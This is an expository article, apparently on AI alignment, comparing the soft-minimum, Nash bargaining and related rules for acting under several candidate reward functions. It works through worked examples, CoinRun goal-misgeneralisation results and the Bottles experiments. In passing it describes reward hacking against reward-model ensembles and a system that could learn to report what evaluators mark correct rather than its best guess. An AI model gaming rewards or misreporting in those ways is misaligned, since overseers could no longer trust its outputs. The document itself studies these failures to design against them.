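# Nash Bargaining, the Moral Parliament and the Soft-Minimum as Ways to Combine Candidate Utility Functions

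## Several reward functions that fit the same evidence

Nash bargaining, the moral parliament and the soft-minimum are rules for choosing when an agent has more than one candidate goal and cannot tell which is right. Economists use Nash bargaining to model how parties divide a gain, the moral parliament comes from philosophical work on moral uncertainty, and the soft-minimum is a mathematical function that smoothly approximates the lowest number in a list. All three come up in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, because training can leave a system with several goals that all fit the data.

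Developers often train such systems by reinforcement learning. The system acts, a reward function assigns a number to the result, and training adjusts the system to collect more reward. (A utility function assigns numbers to whole outcomes, much like a reward function, and the difference will rarely matter here.) Because training covers a finite set of situations, many reward functions may assign the same numbers within that set but different numbers outside it.

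In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on the AXRP podcast, Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI, describes an AI trained on videos of happy people, with videos of sad people earning a lower reward. The rewards fit both "make humans happy" and "make videos of happy humans", since each happy video showed a happy human. A powerful system that acted on the second reading would fill the universe with footage. Armstrong thinks the video reading fits the data best, because the data contain only videos. He ranks the reading about real people below it, but far above any that ties the rewards to stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He calls this a strong belief and says that he has not proven it.

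Everyday concepts can have a similar problem. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short primer that Armstrong co-wrote, uses the example of death. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain reliably came with it. Then surgeons learned to transplant hearts, and a police AI with the old definition would now arrest them. The primer uses the term "model splintering" for cases where a change in the world separates features that had always gone together under one label. The old definition was not a mistake, and nothing in the old evidence would have shown which feature to keep.

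### The coin and the right-hand side

The same thing happened in CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a character starts at the left and must dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, and the only reward was 10 for reaching it. On those levels, rewarding an agent for reaching the coin was equivalent to rewarding it for reaching the right-hand side. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the hazards competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

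This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but does not pursue the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues expect it where some proxy for the intended goal is easier to learn, for instance because it depends on simpler features or gives reward more often. The CoinRun agent has a policy, a way of acting, but no reward function written down inside it that anyone can read off, so "move right" is only one possible description of its behaviour. The experimenters tested one alternative, that the agent was heading for a tall wall, and the results favoured "move right".

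In CoinRun the ambiguity is easy to reduce. Langosco and colleagues found that agents went for the coin much more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the original failure, then found that spreading the training coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to cope with coins anywhere.

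A few varied examples can fail to rule out a proxy goal, though. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves this for training that maximises average reward and stops within a small tolerance of the best possible score. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 in each situation where the proxy and true goal diverge, and nothing elsewhere. If such situations make up no more of the training than the tolerance allows, the agent's average loss stays within the tolerance, and training can accept it. The proposed alternative uses an adversary to pick the training situations in which the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score, which makes the rare cases more common in training. In theory this removes the problem, but in the experiments it reduced the problem without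 always removing it. The method also assumes that developers can train in situations where the proxy and true goal diverge, and that the reward there is reliable.

The happy-humans case breaks that assumption. The AI's evidence about happiness arrives as video, so each further example fits the video reading and the happiness reading equally well. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a closely related result about honesty. They show that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even when the feedback is perfect. Their example is a system that answers questions about the weather, including questions about sunshine, which no instrument measures. It might learn to report its best guess, or to report whatever the evaluators would mark as correct. As long as the evaluators make no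 errors in training, both rules produce the same answers and earn full marks. The theorem does not establish how often training would produce the second kind of system, which would be the most useful thing to know.

### Generating candidates and choosing among them

When the data fit several reward functions, an agent can keep track of the alternatives. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a two-stage method of this kind for ordinary classification tasks. The first stage trains one model with several output heads. Each head has to classify the labelled examples correctly, and a penalty pushes the heads towards independent predictions on unlabelled examples from a new setting. The second stage uses a few labels from the new setting to find out which head is right.

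The unlabelled examples, which show what the agent meets outside training, largely determine which alternative reward functions are worth having. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong gives the example of an image of a handwritten zero on top of another zero, labelled "zero", and a one on top of a one, labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a computer could equally use the upper left curve of either digit, or any of hundreds of other fragments. If the new images include a zero above a one, the useful split is between top and bottom. If they contain digits cut down the middle, a different split is useful.

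In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied the two stages to the game of the same name. Their agent trained in the usual way, then explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved, without receiving any reward. An algorithm compared the images from these levels with rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand side and one for reaching the coin. In one version of the experiment, a human looked at one picture for each function and picked the right one, which provided a single bit of information. In the other, a "prudent" agent maximised the plain average of the two functions without a human choice. The standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, barely better than the 55.50% of a baseline that jumped and ran to the right at random. The prudent agent reached 65.42%, and the agent with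 the human's answer reached 71.70%.

So acting on both functions gave about half the improvement that came from knowing the right one. This is encouraging, but the company was testing its own proprietary algorithm on one game with only two reward functions. The game is also a favorable case, because an agent can often pick up the coin and still go to the right.

Asking a human is better when it works, but the agent may have to decide before anyone can answer, or the person may have no settled answer. Some concepts have more than one legitimate successor. Armstrong points out that "temperature" now has one in physics, defined through energy and entropy, and another in the study of how heat feels to people. A human's answer is also feedback, so it can be interpreted in two ways, as the weather system's marks could. The rules compared here are for cases where the choosing stage leaves more than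 one reward function and the agent has to act anyway.

A *candidate* is one of several utility or reward functions that fit the available evidence. The agent's *credence* in a candidate is the probability it assigns to that candidate being right, and its credences add up to 1. An *option* is anything the agent could do, whether a single act or a plan for the whole future. Each candidate assigns every option a score, and an *aggregation rule* turns these scores into one choice.

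### The Goodhart effect

Picking the most likely candidate and pursuing it as hard as possible is vulnerable to the *Goodhart effect*. In AI, this means that strong optimisation of an imperfect proxy makes the thing it stood for worse. The name comes from Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

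*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a railway junction. An AI controls two switches in front of two trains, which gives four possible settings. People value them at 0.9 when both trains run straight, 0.7 and 0.4 when only one turns, and 0 when both turn and crash. Suppose training leaves the AI with the same values for the first three settings but a value of 1.0 for the crash. An inspector who checked one setting at random would find agreement three times out of four. An AI that chose settings at random would crash the trains a quarter of the time, but one that reliably chose the setting it valued most would crash them every time.

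They generalise this to any world with finitely many states. If people rate no state as perfect, and their ratings are not all the same, then a test that lets the AI be wrong about even one state will accept some value function whose pursuit drives human value to its lowest point. The theorem doesn't cover how likely training is to produce such a function, but it does explain why people look for ways of acting that depend less on any one candidate.

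### The budget example

One small case will serve to compare the rules. An AI has a fixed budget and spends a share *x* of it on making humans happy and the rest, 1 − *x*, on making videos of happy humans. The candidates are the two readings from Armstrong's case:

- R1, "make humans happy", scores an option at *x*. The agent's credence in it is 0.1.
- R2, "make videos of happy humans", scores an option at 1 − *x*. The agent's credence in it is 0.9.

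Both scores run from 0 to 1. The credences are invented, but their order follows Armstrong's view that the video reading fits the data best. This makes the example uncomfortable, because the agent thinks the goal the developers had in mind is the less likely one. The shared scale is also a substantive assumption. The training data doesn't show that a budget spent wholly on happy humans is as good under R1 as a budget spent wholly on videos is under R2.

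Some ways of spending are worse than others whichever candidate is right. If the AI put 0.3 of the budget into each purpose and left 0.4 unspent, it would score 0.3 under both candidates, while an even split of the whole budget would score 0.5 under both. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of options that the AI cannot improve under one candidate without doing worse under another. In this example, every way of spending the full budget lies on the frontier, and plotting R1's score against R2's gives a straight line, so the frontier is flat.

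It would be rounded if money had diminishing returns. If each score grew with the square root of the share, the first tenth of the budget would do far more good than the last, and the scores would compare as follows.

| Share spent on humans | Flat frontier: R1, R2 | Rounded frontier: R1, R2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.32, 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.95, 0.32 |
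| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

A compromise on the rounded frontier gives each candidate most of its maximum value, but on the flat frontier an even split does no better on average than a coin toss between the two extremes. The budget example keeps the flat frontier, which is the harder test.

Four rules can combine the candidates. The soft-minimum gives the lowest-scoring candidates the most weight. Nash bargaining measures each candidate's gain from its disagreement point, the score it is taken to have if no bargain is struck, and maximises the product of these gains, each raised to the power of the candidate's credence. Armstrong's own suggestion in the interview, to add up the logarithms of the scores, is a version of this. The moral parliament gives each candidate delegates in proportion to its credence and has them negotiate and vote. The probability-weighted average, which Armstrong defends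 in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, multiplies each score by the candidate's credence and adds the results, with no special caution. The rules differ in how well they resist Goodhart effects, including when the right candidate is missing from the list, and in how much one dominant candidate can affect the outcome. They also differ in how much they depend on the disagreement point and in whether it matters that the agent decides one thing at a time or everything at once.

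## The soft-minimum: protecting whichever candidate does worst

In the budget example, the probability-weighted average keeps rising as money moves from humans to videos, so an AI that maximises it spends everything on videos. If R2 is right, that is the best possible result. If R1 is right, which the AI itself gives a one-in-ten chance, it has spent the whole budget and made nobody happy. The case for the soft-minimum is that an AI shouldn't accept such a gamble. Any of the candidates may be the right one, so it should avoid any option that would be disastrous under one of them.

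Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas argue in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, a 2021 workshop paper, that each moral system has some non-zero probability of being correct. They conclude that an agent that wants a low probability of any bad outcome should avoid strongly negative scores under any of these systems. The argument is stronger when no further evidence will settle the choice between candidates. *Reward splintering for AI design* considers cases where people's own higher-order preferences allow several ways of extending a concept such as happiness, and recommends a conservative mix of them all.

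Strong optimisation is another reason for caution, because an AI that searches many options for the highest average will tend to find options on which the candidates disagree. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes how language models that learn to maximise the mean score of several reward models quickly find answers that some of the reward models overrate, but not all. Suppose nine out of ten reward models score an answer at 1 and the tenth scores it at 0. Its average is 0.9, so it beats a plainer answer that all ten score at 0.8. A rule that gives most weight to the lowest scores would pick the plainer answer.

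### The formula and its two limits

Let pᵢ be the agent's credence in candidate *i*, and uᵢ the score that candidate *i* assigns to an option. The soft-minimum of the option is

S = −(1/β) log( Σ pᵢ exp(−β uᵢ) )

where Σ adds over all the candidates, log is the natural logarithm, and β, the temperature setting, is a positive number that the designer chooses. The agent works out S for every option and picks the option with the highest S. The exponential turns a low score into a large number, so low-scoring candidates dominate the sum. The logarithm and the division by −β then convert the result back into the units of the original scores. If every candidate gives an option the same score, S equals that score.

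When β is close to 0, exp(−βu) is close to 1 − βu. The credences add up to 1, so the sum is close to 1 minus β times the probability-weighted average. Since log(1 − z) is close to −z when z is small, taking the logarithm and multiplying by −1/β gives approximately the probability-weighted average. The next term in the approximation subtracts β/2 times the variance, which measures how much the candidates disagree, so a small β mildly penalizes disagreement.

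For the other limit, let *m* be the lowest score that any candidate gives the option. Taking exp(−βm) out of the sum gives

S = m − (1/β) log( Σ pᵢ exp(−β(uᵢ − m)) )

As β grows, the terms for candidates with scores above *m* shrink to 0, leaving only the agent's total credence, *q*, in the candidates that score the option at *m* inside the logarithm. The logarithm of *q* is fixed, so dividing it by β sends it to 0 and S approaches *m*, the strict minimum. At any finite β, S lies between *m* and m + log(1/q)/β, which limits how far one candidate's gains can make up for another's loss. With β = 10 and a credence of 0.1 in the worst-scoring candidate, S can exceed that candidate's score by at most 0.23.

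### What the weights do

The influence of each candidate depends on how much S changes when that candidate's score changes a little. Differentiating S with respect to uᵢ gives

wᵢ = pᵢ exp(−β uᵢ) / Σ pⱼ exp(−β uⱼ)

Each of these effective weights is the agent's credence in a candidate, multiplied by a factor that grows as the candidate's score falls, then scaled so that the weights add up to 1. With β = 10, a candidate that scores an option 0.1 lower than another has a factor about 2.7 times as large, and one that scores it 0.5 lower has a factor about 148 times as large. The weights change from option to option, so a candidate that has little weight when its score is high can dominate the choice when its score is low.

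*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same formula from another direction. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and a language model then learns to score well on it. The paper covers the case where the reward is uncertain, for example because several reward models disagree. In its derivation, an adversary shifts the agent's credences to make an option look as bad as possible, but incurs a penalty for the shift. The penalty is 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the shifted credences are from the original ones. (The paper's own β is the inverse of the one here.) The adversary minimizes the average score under the shifted credences plus the penalty. The minimum is exactly S, and the credences that reach it are the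 effective weights. When β is near 0, the penalty is so large that the credences barely move, and S is close to the plain average. The penalty shrinks as β grows, and at very large β the adversary puts nearly all the weight on the worst-scoring candidate.

They also use a Bayesian treatment of the same learning problem, with no adversary, to derive a mirror image of the formula in which disagreement among the reward models raises an option's value. So uncertainty alone doesn't imply pessimism. Pessimism also requires assuming that errors in the scores will tend to hurt the agent. This is plausible when an AI searches hard for high scores, because the search keeps finding options that the candidates score too highly. Armstrong, who defends the plain average, objects that minimum rules discard what the agent knows about trade-offs.

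### Solving the budget example

The strict minimum is the lower of the two scores, *x* and 1 − *x*, and it is highest when they are equal, at *x* = 0.5. The credences don't affect this, so an agent with a credence of one in a million in R1 would also spend half its budget on R1.

The soft-minimum takes credences into account. Moving a little money from videos to humans raises R1's score by exactly as much as it lowers R2's, so S stops rising when the two effective weights are equal:

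0.1 exp(−βx) = 0.9 exp(−β(1 − x))

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

x = 1/2 − log 9 / (2β)

Since log 9 is about 2.2, β = 10 gives *x* = 0.39. When β is about 2.2 or less, *x* is 0 and the AI spends the whole budget on videos, as it would under the probability-weighted average. At *x* = 0.39, the imagined adversary has moved the credences from 0.1 and 0.9 to 0.5 and 0.5. The average score under the new credences is 0.50, and adding the 0.05 penalty for moving them gives S = 0.55.

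| β | Share spent on humans (R1's score) | R2's score | Probability-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 or less | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Strict minimum | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last column shows how much caution lowers the average score. With β = 10, the agent gives up about a third of the average score it could have had, partly because the frontier is flat. On the rounded frontier with the same β, the agent would put 0.37 of the budget into humans and get scores of 0.60 and 0.80. The average would be 0.78, against a best possible 0.91.

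Credences enter the solution only through a logarithm, so the budget shares change slowly as credences change. With β = 10, cutting the credence in R1 from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers its share from 0.39 to 0.27. The value of β can easily matter more, and nothing in the budget example determines it. Hahami and colleagues set β from the coefficient of a penalty that RLHF already uses to keep a language model close to its starting point. They do this for simplicity, and say that β and the coefficient have distinct roles and need not match.

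The variance approximation to the soft-minimum is popular, but it can be badly wrong when β is large. If the AI spends everything on videos, the average utility is 0.9 and the variance is 0.09. With β = 30, the approximation gives −0.45, even though the option's utility is at least 0 under every candidate. The exact soft-minimum is about 0.08.

When there are many candidates, a very large β can cause what Smith and colleagues call decision paralysis. With enough objectives, every possible action may score below zero on at least one of them, so the agent does nothing. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agent should ask a human when the soft-minimum rules out an action that a plain sum would have chosen and no other usable plan exists.

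### With and without credences

Many uses of the soft-minimum leave out the credences and compute −(1/β) log( Σ exp(−β uᵢ) ). This ranks options as the weighted form would if every candidate were equally likely. In the budget example it gives *x* = 0.5 at every β, because the two candidates then differ only in their scores. As β grows, both forms approach the strict minimum.

The unweighted form may suit an agent that has no credences worth trusting, but its answer depends on how the designer lists the candidates. Suppose the designer split R2 into "make colour videos of happy humans" and "make black-and-white videos of happy humans", and both gave every option the same score as R2 did. With β = 10, the unweighted form would lower the share for humans from 0.50 to 0.47, only because R2 now counts twice. In the weighted form, the two versions would divide R2's credence of 0.9 between them,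 and the share would stay at 0.39.

### The Bottles experiments

The best-documented tests of this family of rules come from Smith and colleagues, who compared several versions in 2021. They call the approach *soft maximin* because the agent picks the option with the highest soft-minimum. Their agents learned four small grid games that Vamplew and colleagues had designed earlier. Each game has a performance objective for doing the task and an alignment objective for avoiding side effects.

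In BreakableBottles, the agent carries two bottles from one end of a corridor to the other. It can carry both together, but then it has a 10% chance on each tile of dropping one, which breaks. UnbreakableBottles is the same except that the agent can pick up a dropped bottle. In Sokoban, a box blocks the way, and the agent can push it into a corner, where it stays for good, or take more steps and push it somewhere it can be moved back from. In Doors, the agent can take a quick route and leave the doors open behind it, which incurs a penalty, close the doors, or walk the long way round.

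The agents kept a running estimate, for each objective, of the future reward that an action would bring. Smith and colleagues passed each estimate through a curve that punishes low values heavily, then added the results. They tried four curves:

- ELA uses 1 − exp(−x). It ranks actions exactly as the unweighted soft-minimum with β = 1, because S only takes the logarithm of the same sum of exponentials.
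- SFELLA uses the same curve below zero and log(x + 1) above it, so large gains still count for something.
- LELA adds *x* to the ELA curve, so that value keeps rising at least in a straight line.
- SEBA leaves the performance objective alone and uses minus the square of the alignment objective.

The benchmark was a threshold method from Vamplew and colleagues, which first brings the alignment objective up to a set level and then maximises performance. The combined score used to compare methods counted one unit of alignment as 10 to 50 units of performance, depending on the game. In a revised version, *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) ran each condition 100 times for 5,000 episodes and added a plain sum of the two objectives as a comparison. The table gives mean scores during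 learning at the original reward scales.

| Game | Workshop: ELA | Workshop: SFELLA | Workshop: threshold | Revised: SFELLA | Revised: threshold | Revised: plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | 4.61 | 5.57 | 2.55 | 6.54 | 1.81 | 1.48 |
| UnbreakableBottles | 18.07 | 27.44 | 26.40 | 27.99 | 27.09 | 28.76 |
| Doors | 3.20 | 4.31 | 4.51 | 4.38 | 3.87 | −0.47 |
| Sokoban | 10.55 | 11.06 | 10.91 | −10.29 | 10.76 | −14.97 |

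SFELLA did clearly better than the plain sum in BreakableBottles, where a mistake is permanent, and slightly worse in UnbreakableBottles, where the agent can undo it. This is roughly what one would hope for from a cautious rule. The Sokoban result is harder to trust, because SFELLA's score changed from 11.06 in the workshop table to −10.29 in the revised one.

The gains were in learning speed, and after training the best of the new functions performed about as well as the threshold method. Smith and colleagues think the smooth curves helped because they gave the agent feedback across the whole range of scores and not only at a threshold. SFELLA generally got worse as they rounded the scores more coarsely, which fits this explanation. SFELLA also lost its lead in BreakableBottles when they transformed each reward as it arrived instead of transforming the agent's estimates.

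The scale of the rewards strongly affected the results, especially for ELA. When Smith and colleagues multiplied the performance reward by 100 in the workshop experiments, ELA's score in BreakableBottles fell from 4.61 to −16.27, while SFELLA's fell only from 5.57 to 5.38. They point out that ELA is almost insensitive to differences among scores well above zero. They had designed the curves for scores between about −3 and 3, but the rewards in the games ranged much more widely.

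The soft-minimum assumes that all candidates score options on a common scale, so that a loss of 0.1 is equally serious under each. Rescaling one candidate would therefore change its influence. The soft-minimum also assumes comparable zeros, because adding a positive constant to all of one candidate's scores reduces that candidate's weight without changing its ranking of the options.

In the journal version, *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022) report that SFELLA learned faster than the threshold method on three of the four games. They also compared SFELLA with an older rule called MORE, which adds up −exp(−x) and so gives the same ranking as ELA. The two rules did about equally well on a simple foraging task. When they added a resource that did not run out, SFELLA collected more of it than MORE did and gave up very little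 of the original resource. They say that protection against Goodhart effects motivates their work but that they did not test for it.

### Known goals and rival guesses

These experiments bear only indirectly on an agent with several candidates. The objectives in the Bottles games are known goals. The designers want the bottles delivered and unbroken, and the agent receives both rewards throughout, so breaking a bottle is a real loss. In the budget example, only one candidate is right, so at most one of the two possible losses is real. People often prefer a balance of the things they value, and balancing known goals requires no credences. That preference doesn't justify avoiding the worst case across rival guesses about one goal, which needs a separate argument.

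Some later work on language models also combines known goals. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) addresses two problems with simply adding rewards together. Many slightly positive scores can hide a critically low one, such as a score for political bias in an answer about an election, and the sum also rewards further gains on qualities that are already good enough. The paper therefore transforms each reward before adding, so that improvements count for more when the reward is unacceptably low.

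The closest match to rival guesses is a group of reward models that all try to predict the same human preferences. Hahami and colleagues show that three rules already used to combine such models are special cases or approximations of the soft-minimum: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Their paper is theoretical, but it reviews earlier experiments by Coste and colleagues in which the pessimistic rules reduced reward hacking, where scores rise without real improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the minimum can do worse than the mean when there are too few reward models or they are too alike.

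Hahami and colleagues also stress that the formula is only as good as its credences. Disagreement between the reward models has to reflect how likely they are to be wrong, but the models can share failures. If they all overrate the same kind of answer, its lowest score is also high, and the soft-minimum gives the agent no reason to avoid it.

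## Nash bargaining: maximising the product of gains

Unlike the soft-minimum, Nash bargaining doesn't require candidates to score options on a common scale or a designer to choose β. Suppose R1 scored the budget options from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, with the same ranking. The probability-weighted average would switch from spending everything on videos to spending everything on humans. The soft-minimum with β = 10 would cut the share for humans from 0.39 to about 0.01, because R1's scores would now look high. Nash bargaining would give humans a tenth of the budget on either scale.

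The rule counts gains from a disagreement point. In the budget example, the simplest one is a score of 0 under both readings, which is what the AI would get by leaving the budget unspent. Choosing a different point can change the outcome a good deal.

### Nash's problem and his axioms

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked how much two people should each expect to gain when they can cooperate in several ways and neither can affect the other without consent. In his example, Bill and Jack can swap goods but have no money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat, and each man assigns every item a value. In Nash's solution, Bill hands over everything but the box, and Jack hands over everything but the hat. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, and their product, 60, is the highest any trade can achieve. If Bill kept the ball, which he values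 at 2 and Jack at 1, the gains would be 14 and 4. The sum would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 56.

The numbers describe how each man ranks gambles. If Jack is indifferent between one item and an even chance of two others, its number lies halfway between theirs. This leaves the zero and the unit of each man's scale free. Nash sets the zero at "no deal" for both men, but the unit stays arbitrary, so multiplying all of Jack's numbers by 20 would describe the same preferences. A rule that maximised the sum would then give him all nine items. The product of the gains becomes 20 times as large for every trade, so the same trade still maximises it.

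Nash did not start from the product. He listed conditions that any reasonable solution should meet and proved that only the product meets them. In modern terms there are four:

- Efficiency: the parties never settle on an option if another would be better for both.
- Symmetry: if the situation looks the same from both sides, both gain the same amount.
- Independence of scale: changing the unit of one party's utility doesn't change the solution.
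- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear but the solution is still available, it stays the solution.

We start the proof by plotting every available pair of gains as a point, including those from lotteries between options, since the parties could agree to a lottery. We then choose the units so that the point with the largest product becomes (1, 1). Every available point must now lie on or below the line where the gains add up to 2. If (1.5, 0.8) were available, for instance, a lottery with a 10% chance of it and a 90% chance of (1, 1) would give (1.05, 0.98). The product of those gains is about 1.03, which contradicts the largest product being 1.

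We can now draw a large square that contains all the points, has one side on that line and is symmetrical between the parties. If every point in the square were available, symmetry would require equal gains, and the only efficient point with equal gains is (1, 1). The real options are a subset of the square that includes (1, 1), so by the independence of irrelevant alternatives (1, 1) is the solution there too. Independence of scale then lets us change back to the original units.

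The fourth axiom is the disputed one. Suppose R1 and R2 had equal credences, so that the AI split the budget evenly, and a new law then capped spending on videos at half. An even split is still available, so Nash's solution doesn't change, although R2 now gets its best possible result and R1 gets only half of its best. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of its best available gain, would shift the split to two thirds for humans and one third for videos. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, trace the objection to Luce and Raiffa, who suggested in 1957 that a person's aspirations change with the best result on offer. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think the objection has about as much merit for moral theories as for people. It seems weaker for an AI that is guessing at its goal, because the cap is no evidence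 about which reading is right and only removes options the AI was not going to choose.

Economists also defend the product by modelling the haggling. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) goes through a standard model in which two parties take turns to propose a split and each delay costs them both. If every round of delay shrinks the pie by a tenth, the party that proposes first gets about 0.53 of it. As delay becomes cheaper, the split approaches Nash's solution. That is a good reason to expect the product when people bargain, but it doesn't carry over to candidates, which make no offers and lose nothing by waiting. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt accept that talk of theories bargaining is only metaphorical. For candidates, the case for the product has to rest on the axioms and on whether its choices seem sensible. (A training method for language models called "Nash learning from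 human feedback" is unrelated, since it looks for an equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, and not for a bargain.)

### Adding credences

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the two people with the moral theories that one person finds credible. The person will usually believe some theories more than others, so the symmetry axiom has to go. Their rule maximises

N = Π (uᵢ − dᵢ)^pᵢ

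where Π multiplies over all the candidates, dᵢ is the disagreement score of candidate *i*, and uᵢ and pᵢ mean what they did in the soft-minimum. Only options that score at least dᵢ under every candidate are eligible. Without this condition, two losses could multiply to a positive number in the unweighted version and look like a success.

*Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, a 2025 essay, uses votes to explain why credences appear as exponents. Suppose ten shareholders bargain as equals, and nine of them want the same thing. Nine of the ten factors in the product are then identical, so it equals the lone shareholder's gain times the ninth power of the gain common to the other nine. Taking the tenth root doesn't change which option is best, and it leaves exponents of 0.1 and 0.9, which are the two sides' shares of the vote.

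The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the agent can equally maximise

Σ pᵢ log(uᵢ − dᵢ)

Nash bargaining maximises the probability-weighted average of the logarithms of the gains, rather than of the scores. Doubling a gain therefore counts equally whatever its size, so raising one candidate's gain from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as raising an equally credible candidate's gain from 0.4 to 0.8. Armstrong's suggestion of maximising log(R1) + log(R2) is the same rule with equal credences and a disagreement point of zero.

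Splitting a candidate into identical copies makes no difference, because multiplying a gain to the power 0.45 by the same gain to the power 0.45 gives that gain to the power 0.9. If the designer splits R2 into colour and black-and-white videos and divides its credence between them, the AI spends its budget exactly as before. Under Armstrong's unweighted sum, however, listing R2 twice would lower the share for humans from a half to a third.

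Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this in favour of bargaining over the "my favourite theory" approach, which follows the theory with the highest credence. If someone split R2 into ten versions with a credence of 0.09 each, R1 would become the favourite at 0.1, and that approach would give the whole budget to humans. Bargaining has no such advantage over the weighted soft-minimum or the probability-weighted average, which are also unaffected by copies.

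### The budget example and the common scale

With both disagreement scores at 0, the AI maximises

0.1 log x + 0.9 log(1 − x)

The slope is 0.1/x − 0.9/(1 − x), which is zero when 0.1(1 − x) = 0.9x, so x = 0.1. The share spent on humans equals the credence in R1. On the flat frontier this holds for any credences, so a reading with a credence of 0.3 would get 0.3 of the money. The probability-weighted average falls from 0.90 to 0.82, compared with a fall to 0.59 under the soft-minimum with β = 10.

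The result also holds on the rounded frontier, where each score is the square root of the share spent. The logarithm of a square root is half the logarithm, so the sum halves and its peak stays at a share of 0.1. The scores there are 0.32 and 0.95, and their weighted average is 0.89, close to the best possible 0.91.

Many people find allocation in proportion to credence attractive in its own right. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe a donor, Jane, torn between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. They find it intuitive that she should divide her fortune in line with her credences, and add that philanthropists already use something like this approach to distribute billions of dollars.

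Kaczmarek and colleagues also explain why a common scale is hard to find. A gambler can measure every outcome at a casino table in dollars, but nothing similar converts one moral theory's units into another's. Reward functions that a system infers from data have the same problem, so the budget example had to assume a shared scale. Nash bargaining doesn't need that assumption. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes the practical benefit that designers don't have to tune the relative sizes of the rewards. In the Bottles experiments, by contrast, multiplying one reward by 100 ruined the ELA agent's results.

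Independence of scale also has a drawback. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* gives the example of two people dividing a pie. One values each slice equally, and the other is risk-averse and values a share at its square root. Nash's solution makes no allowance for risk aversion and gives the risk-averse person only a third of the pie, because the square root rises steeply near zero and a small slice already brings that person a large gain.

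Something similar happens in the budget example if only R1 has diminishing returns. When R1 scores √x and R2 still scores 1 − x, the share for humans drops from 0.10 to about 0.05. This looks unfair between people, since one of them gets less for being risk-averse, but it is easier to accept between candidates because R1's score rises from 0.10 to 0.23 despite the smaller share.

A more serious problem is that the rule can't compare how much a choice matters to different candidates. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe someone who slightly prefers the taste of meat and has a credence of 0.6 that eating it is fine and 0.4 that it is on a par with cannibalism. Most people would think this person should probably refrain. If eating meat and refraining are the only options, and each view's disagreement score is the score it gives its worse option, Nash bargaining would have the person eat meat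 with probability 0.6. Saying that one view has far more at stake than the other requires a common scale, which the rule doesn't use. The rule can still reflect that a choice is unusually important by one theory's own standards, but only when the person considers it together with other choices.

### Effective weights

In the soft-minimum, a candidate's effective weight was proportional to its credence times exp(−βu). The matching weight for Nash bargaining comes from differentiating the sum of logarithms with respect to uᵢ:

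wᵢ = pᵢ / (uᵢ − dᵢ)

In Nash bargaining, halving a candidate's gain doubles its weight, whatever the size of the gain. Under the soft-minimum, a drop of 0.1 in a candidate's score multiplies its weight by the same factor anywhere on the scale. The table compares the factors by which the two methods multiply a candidate's credence, with both scaled to equal 1 at a score of 1. It uses β = 3 because the soft-minimum then gives humans 0.13 of the budget, close to the Nash share.

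| Score, with a disagreement score of 0 | Nash factor | Soft-minimum factor, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 14.9 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 19.5 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 20.0 |

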